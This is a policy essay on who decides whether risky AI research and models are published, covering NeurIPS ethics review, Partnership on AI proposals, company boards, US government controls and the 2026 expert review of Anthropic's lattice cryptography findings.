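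In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the main review by the programme committee as the "sole decision-making process" for accepting papers. Ethics reviewers only advise the committee and suggest changes. The committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the Code of Ethics, but it rarely does, and in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

NeurIPS's formal powers go further. Its *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) allows it to refuse to let authors present a paper, investigate the paper after the conference, revoke its publication status, inform the authors' employers and impose sanctions at future conferences. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. They should also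 provide enough information to reproduce their results, which can include the model weights, but the conference's guidelines have no rule for cases where these two requirements conflict. The conference has considerable power over a researcher's career but little over release, since revoking a paper's status does not remove the copies people already have.

### The Partnership on AI's design

The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups, spent two years consulting researchers on what each party should do, against the background of the GPT-2 release and the NeurIPS trial. Part of the consultation took place in a workshop with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The resulting report, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), makes six recommendations to researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

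Researchers should explain what their work adds, why they did it, what consequences it might have and how much computing it used. Reporting the computing helps others judge who could afford to replicate a result, which mattered a good deal with GPT-2. The effort should match the size of the advance, so a small improvement may need only a sentence citing an earlier discussion. Researchers should also make such discussions a normal part of their work.

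The white paper recommends that research leaders review possible harms early in a project and praise people who point them out. Teams could then change a project before it produces a dangerous result, and conferences would rarely need to withhold a paper. Some companies already had internal reviews but published few details. Universities generally had only ethics boards that protect study participants.

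For conferences and journals, the Partnership's main idea is to separate assessing how well a paper discusses its consequences from deciding whether it is too dangerous to publish. Ordinary reviewers would do only the first, much as they assess how well a paper covers earlier research. If an otherwise acceptable paper seemed to carry a significant risk, it would go to a separate panel of experts from several disciplines. The panel would first look for a way to publish the work in some form. It could ask the authors to remove details that would help an attacker, release the work in stages, or give the code only to vetted people. If none of these was enough, the paper could still be withheld.

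The panel must not base its judgement solely on the risks the authors describe. If describing risks frankly could get a paper rejected, authors would have a reason to leave them out, and the most candid would fare worst. Partnership on AI also expects that authors will miss some risks and that companies might steer attention away from dangers in their core business. Ordinary reviewers would therefore give authors credit for being frank, while the panel makes its own inquiries. This separation is the best feature of the proposal, though it works only if authors trust it. The rule about proportion creates a similar temptation, because authors could avoid some of the work by playing down their contribution.

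The white paper leaves each conference to decide who sends papers to the panel and who oversees the panel. Not specifying who sends papers is a serious gap, given how rarely the NeurIPS committees flagged the same papers a few months later.

### Preprints, expertise and disputed risks

The most damaging objection to conference review is that it comes too late. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on its own website and the Brown students put their copy online, so no conference had a say in either release. Hecht and colleagues hoped that technology journalists would provide a second check by asking about the harms of preprints, and some of them wanted the press to stop covering preprints altogether. The Partnership on AI encourages authors to report risks wherever they publish, and argues that conferences can still shape researchers' habits because their careers depend on conferences. That may well influence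 what people choose to work on, but it doesn't let conferences prevent the release of a paper that an author has already posted.

Critics also doubt that reviewers have the time or knowledge. The Partnership acknowledges that peer review is already overstretched and suggests a shared database of experts. It also notes that nobody pays reviewers directly and that experts from outside the field may have no employer to cover their time. NeurIPS has managed to find volunteers, with 396 ethics reviewers by 2023, but finding people with the right knowledge is harder. Of its 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, 92 had expertise in discrimination and bias but only 34 in privacy and security. Judging the mousepox paper would have required classified intelligence, which even a security specialist may lack.

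There is also no agreement on what counts as risky. The Partnership suggests sorting AI research into levels, like the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Work might rank higher if it made some activity much easier to do on a large scale, enabled impersonation or departed radically from existing methods. People will weigh these factors differently, but the Partnership replies that peer review works even though reviewers disagree about which papers are good enough. The comparison is only partly fair, because a wrongly rejected paper can go to another conference but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous one. Journals had an easier task with stem cell research because they could follow guidelines from an international scientific society.

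### A board on the biosecurity model

A standing body could build up expertise that a conference has to assemble again each year. The Partnership encouraged the field to consider one modelled on the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The US government set up the NSABB after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the subsequent anthrax letters, to advise on biological research that others could misuse. The Partnership hoped the AI field would act without waiting for a similar shock.

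The board's best-known case concerned H5N1 bird flu. Two laboratories had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The board recommended removing parts of the research before publication, then reversed its advice after seeing a revised manuscript. The case shows that such a board can raise security concerns about a paper's details before publication. But the board could only advise, and as the Partnership on AI points out, the reversal left it unclear whether anyone would have followed the original recommendation. The board is also American, and a similar one for AI would need counterparts in other countries, or authors could publish elsewhere.

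### What researchers wanted in 2019

Any such arrangement depends on researchers' cooperation, and some evidence suggests they would have cooperated. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. They emailed 3,030 researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and their work was less cited on average.

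The survey defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing work that has "some chance of adverse impacts". The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour and be able to change the outcome, for instance by keeping part of the research private. Taking the cost into account, 20% of respondents strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed that research institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practise it.

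That 59% supported a serious conversation within an institution, with the authors taking part. The question did not mention conferences or say who would decide if the authors disagreed. Other answers suggest that researchers might have accepted some limits on release. While 84% thought authors must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Respondents also rated their trust in scientific associations to shape advanced AI in the public interest above 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, while those working in the United States rated the US military 0.73. Researchers might therefore have initially trusted a shared scientific body more than one run by the armed forces.

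Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, before NeurIPS required impact statements and before most people had used a capable chatbot. The results are therefore poor evidence of what researchers want in 2026.

### Controlled disclosure

By then, the debate also covered companies that withhold too much. A company may announce that its new model is safe enough to release while keeping back the test questions and scoring rules behind that conclusion. Some of this material is dangerous, such as tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding material for security or commercial reasons. In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues proposed in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the conference let authors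 keep dangerous material private but limit what they can claim based on it.

The rules would apply to papers claiming that a highly capable model is safe or adequately controlled, including any that report tests for abilities such as autonomous hacking. Authors would list each safety claim, the evidence needed to check it, and one of three levels of disclosure.

| Disclosure | When it applies | What authors provide | What they may claim |
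|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publishing the material adds no significant risk | Enough to rerun the test, including questions, code and scoring rules | An ordinary scientific finding |
| Controlled | Publishing would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, and a public summary that justifies each omission | A strong but qualified finding |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | A public explanation of why | Background only, and not that a model is safe to release |

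Authors would choose the level, ordinary reviewers would check that it suited the claim, and the confidential panel could object if the material was not sensitive enough to keep private. A company could still refuse to show anyone its evidence, but it could not then present its conclusion as a strong scientific result. This is a better use of a conference's power than trying to stop papers that are already online, because the conference controls its own endorsement. The panel could itself leak dangerous material, so Vishwarupe and colleagues would spread the work among several organisations equipped for secure review.

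A conference can impose such terms only on papers that authors choose to submit. The proposal's main example is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations, but important passages remained redacted and other researchers could not reproduce the safety findings. Anthropic did not need a conference's approval for any of this. According to the proposal, stricter standards at NeurIPS would still spread, because companies' reports cite NeurIPS papers and regulators draw on peer-reviewed research. That is plausible for the methods companies use to test their models, but less so for what a company says about its newest model on release day.

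## Companies, governments and an expert panel decide (2022 to 2026)

Companies that build the strongest AI models usually decide for themselves whether to let people use a model or download its weights, and whether to publish a finding, such as a training method or a way to break a code. A company that has kept the weights can later withdraw access to the model, but it cannot take back a published finding. By 2026, companies sometimes withheld a model but published mathematics it had discovered.

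### Review inside companies

Connor Leahy, the student who held back a copy of GPT-2 in 2019, later co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that published its policy on sharing dangerous information. Outsiders can rarely compare it with other companies' policies. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) expected most AI companies to have similar policies but to keep them private (*How to design an AI ethics board*).

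They suggested that a company could involve an ethics board in these decisions. The board could write general rules, for instance that outsiders should use strong models only through the company's servers, where the company can check who its customers are and cut off those who misuse the models. It could also examine individual models and papers, either by assessing the risk itself, checking an assessment by staff, or hiring outsiders to do one. Depending on its powers, it might veto a release or at least delay it.

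Company review boards have a mixed record. A review committee at DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Google shut down an external advisory council one week after announcing it, because people objected to some of its members. At Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them. If a company can ignore its board, the members can do little except leave. But Schuett and colleagues point out that other teams may rely on a stronger board and assess risks less thoroughly themselves.

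OpenAI tightened its rules for models in November 2026 with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which requires a model to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The first review addresses the damage a model can do before any customer sees it. But OpenAI still makes the decision, and its rules do not bind competitors with a similar model.

### Researchers against their employer

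Company review also determines what employees may tell outsiders. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was the job.

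If Korbak is right, OpenAI accepted contact with METR but objected to how it took place. To judge the case, an outsider would still need to know what the researchers passed on, whether METR was entitled to have it, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone for a similar breach unrelated to safety. The researchers also wrote in a letter that they feared the communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who are unsure of the rules may say less than they are allowed to.

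A company does need some rule like this, because the unilateralist's curse would apply within the firm if every employee could share any result. But the same rule lets a company hide evidence that its model is unsafe. Schuett and colleagues had considered a similar conflict, in which an engineer finds a severe safety flaw and a manager who wants to release the model threatens to fire the engineer. They suggested that engineers could report such flaws to an ethics board. Since the board would be part of the company or under contract to it, the engineer could report the flaw without leaking secrets. They thought the idea was very promising but warned that it could easily make things worse, and it works only if staff trust the board.

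### The US government steps in

Until 2026 the US government had mostly left decisions about AI models to the companies. An executive order that June called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls (legal limits on what companies may supply abroad) to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

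*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in the law and national security publication Lawfare, described the result as a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its two best models for almost three weeks has good reason to treat a request as an order.

A government can enforce its decisions, and it has the classified intelligence that the mousepox researchers and their editors lacked. But it is still a single decider, and in Bostrom and colleagues' model it makes as many mistakes as any other individual. Others could catch some of those mistakes if they knew the reasons for each decision, but in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

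### Anthropic's lattice results

The June measures covered models. In November, a decision about findings drew more public attention, and this time a panel of outside experts took part.

Much of the internet relies on RSA and related methods of encryption, which a large quantum computer could break. No such computer exists yet, but someone could store encrypted data now and decrypt it years later. Governments and companies are therefore switching to post-quantum cryptography, which should also withstand quantum computers. Post-quantum standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) include ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that ML-KEM already protects about 70%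 of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare.

An unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice these standards rely on. Anthropic shared its results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, and CIRG issued its assessment the same day.

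The most detailed account of how the group formed is Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026). It is an AI-written summary of remarks by Drake, an Ethereum Foundation researcher who is not listed as a member of CIRG, so some details may be wrong. Drake said that Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa, of the Swiss university EPFL, had founded an initiative to coordinate AI labs, NIST and academics. He said that about 20 specialists in lattice cryptography met at MIT, and that Anthropic then sent out a package of roughly 26 results.

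CIRG lists 21 members, including Fenzi and Chiesa, who serve in a personal capacity. None lists Anthropic as an affiliation. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the public learned of the group from Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, who then had to explain that it was "not an Anthropic group". Its members appear independent of the company, although they depended on Anthropic to show them the results.

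Nothing indicates that CIRG could have stopped or delayed publication. It offers to "advise on how to disclose a break", and Otto noted that its website did not specify whether it had formal authority. Drake said that Anthropic moved publication from Wednesday 25 November to Friday because of Thanksgiving, and later to the following Monday. Anthropic may have listened to the panel about timing, but it chose the date. CIRG therefore resembles the expert advisory body that the Partnership on AI had encouraged the field to consider.

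### What the panel concluded

CIRG found that the attack was a theoretical advance but not a practical threat to the standards. Three independent researchers also confirmed to NPR that the attack works in theory (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

A lattice of this kind consists of k components, each of size n. For a fixed k, the new attack takes about n^O(log n) steps (quasi-polynomial time). Ignoring the hidden constants and using base-2 logarithms, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log n) from 2^64 to 2^81, while an attack that took 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512. Making n larger therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

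But ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels by keeping n at 256 and increasing k, and the attack's cost still rises steeply with k. The constants also matter a great deal at practical sizes. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the weakest version of either standard. The best earlier attacks require much less computation. The group found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers, or in quantum attacks on lattices without this special structure. Some of Anthropic's other results gave further reason to trust those simpler lattices.

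CIRG advised organisations to keep switching to post-quantum cryptography, to use the highest security level they can support, and to combine systems based on different mathematics. It urged NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, and asked AI companies to share which systems had resisted attack as well as which had not. On 3 December NIST said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

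The estimate may not last. According to Drake, Anthropic lowered the number of operations the attack was projected to need from about 2^10,000 to 2^1,000 shortly before publication. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and expects further improvements soon, but it could not tell whether they would ever make the attack practical. A panel judging such a finding has to guess what others will do with it, and AI makes that harder by speeding up improvements.

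### The cost of consulting

For about two weeks before the papers appeared, rumours spread, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. Basis Desk reports that Drake blamed accidental leaks, because too many people knew and they used ordinary workplace software instead of an encrypted messaging service. If each person who knew independently had a 5% chance of letting something slip, the chance of at least one leak would be 23% with five people and 64% with 20.

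The panel's appearance made things worse because, as Knodel (2026) observed in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, people took the existence of a body for giving calm advice as evidence of a catastrophe. Knodel still thinks the arrangement worked and wants more institutions like it. This view seems right on the whole, since the false alarm lasted days and the expert assessment arrived with the papers. But the result that the panel's members had to keep quiet about turned out to be harmless, and a leak about a usable attack would have done far more damage.

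### Weaknesses that stayed secret

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had also separately discovered more serious weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers.

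In this case the companies reported to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Their statement does not mention a role for CIRG. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged government agencies and businesses to upgrade their encryption immediately. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal's report that this warning followed private disclosures by AI companies.

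In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and coordinated publication with them. The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public. HAWK had been vulnerable since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, but nobody depended on it yet.

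| Finding in 2026 | Use of the cryptography | People told before the public | Material published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK (July) | Proposed standard, not in use | HAWK's designers | The attack |
| Lattice attack (November) | Standards already in use | Outside cryptographers, including CIRG members | The attack and related results |
| Other weaknesses (December) | In wide use | US government | That they exist, but not the methods |

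Outside experts thus had a visible part in the case where publishing was fairly safe, while the government was the main adviser in the riskier case. There are good reasons to turn to the government, which can warn organisations that run critical systems and can keep a secret better than a group of academics. But the NSA also gathers intelligence by breaking codes, so it can benefit when a weakness stays secret. Here it publicly told everyone to abandon the older systems, which would make any such benefit short-lived. Still, without an independent body that has seen the findings, the public must take the companies' and the government's word that withholding the methods is justified.

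Rivals now know from the announcement alone that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and that current AI can find them, so a search is likely to succeed. The companies presumably accepted this because organisations would not hurry to replace their encryption without a reason.

### Would a panel work elsewhere in AI?

Cryptography was unusually well suited to a shared panel. Its experts agree on what counts as a break and can estimate how many operations an attack would take. They also had a defence to recommend, since NIST had published standards that organisations were already adopting. As far as the panel knew, only Anthropic had the results, and it chose to wait.

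Much other AI research lacks these conditions. Nobody can calculate how much a more persuasive language model would help a propagandist, and OpenAI's critics and defenders argued about this over GPT-2. If people disagree about the size of a risk, a panel's decision may depend mainly on who sits on it. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection about defences also applies, because people cannot replace their habit of trusting a familiar voice the way an organisation can replace an encryption method. A panel would probably do better with AI that finds flaws in software, because experts can test whether an attack works and programmers can often repair the flaw. It could find qualified experts on biological weapons, but asking them to check a dangerous recipe would spread it.

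Lattice cryptographers also have a stake in the survival of the systems they study. CIRG still urged NIST to develop alternatives, which is some evidence of its independence. Independence would be harder for a similar panel on AI models, because many of the people best able to judge a new model work for its maker or a competitor.

### How long restraint can last

A panel binds only those who bring it their findings, and as in the model of voting with outsiders, one group that stays away can undo everyone else's caution. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how soon that could happen. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed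 models available to the public. In 2019, outsiders could first download a model similar to GPT-2 about four to seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

This figure measures general ability, and the gap can differ for a particular dangerous skill. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The general figure also leaves out models that companies have not released, including those that found the weaknesses in cryptography, so open-weight models may need longer to match them. But a rival that knows where to look does not need an equally strong model, and it may have a strong closed model of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which suggests that neither could have kept the subject to itself for long.

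Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. Parekh notes that governments had set deadlines as late as 2035 for the wider transition. Secrecy might last long enough to protect the two companies, but it is unlikely to last until everyone else has switched.
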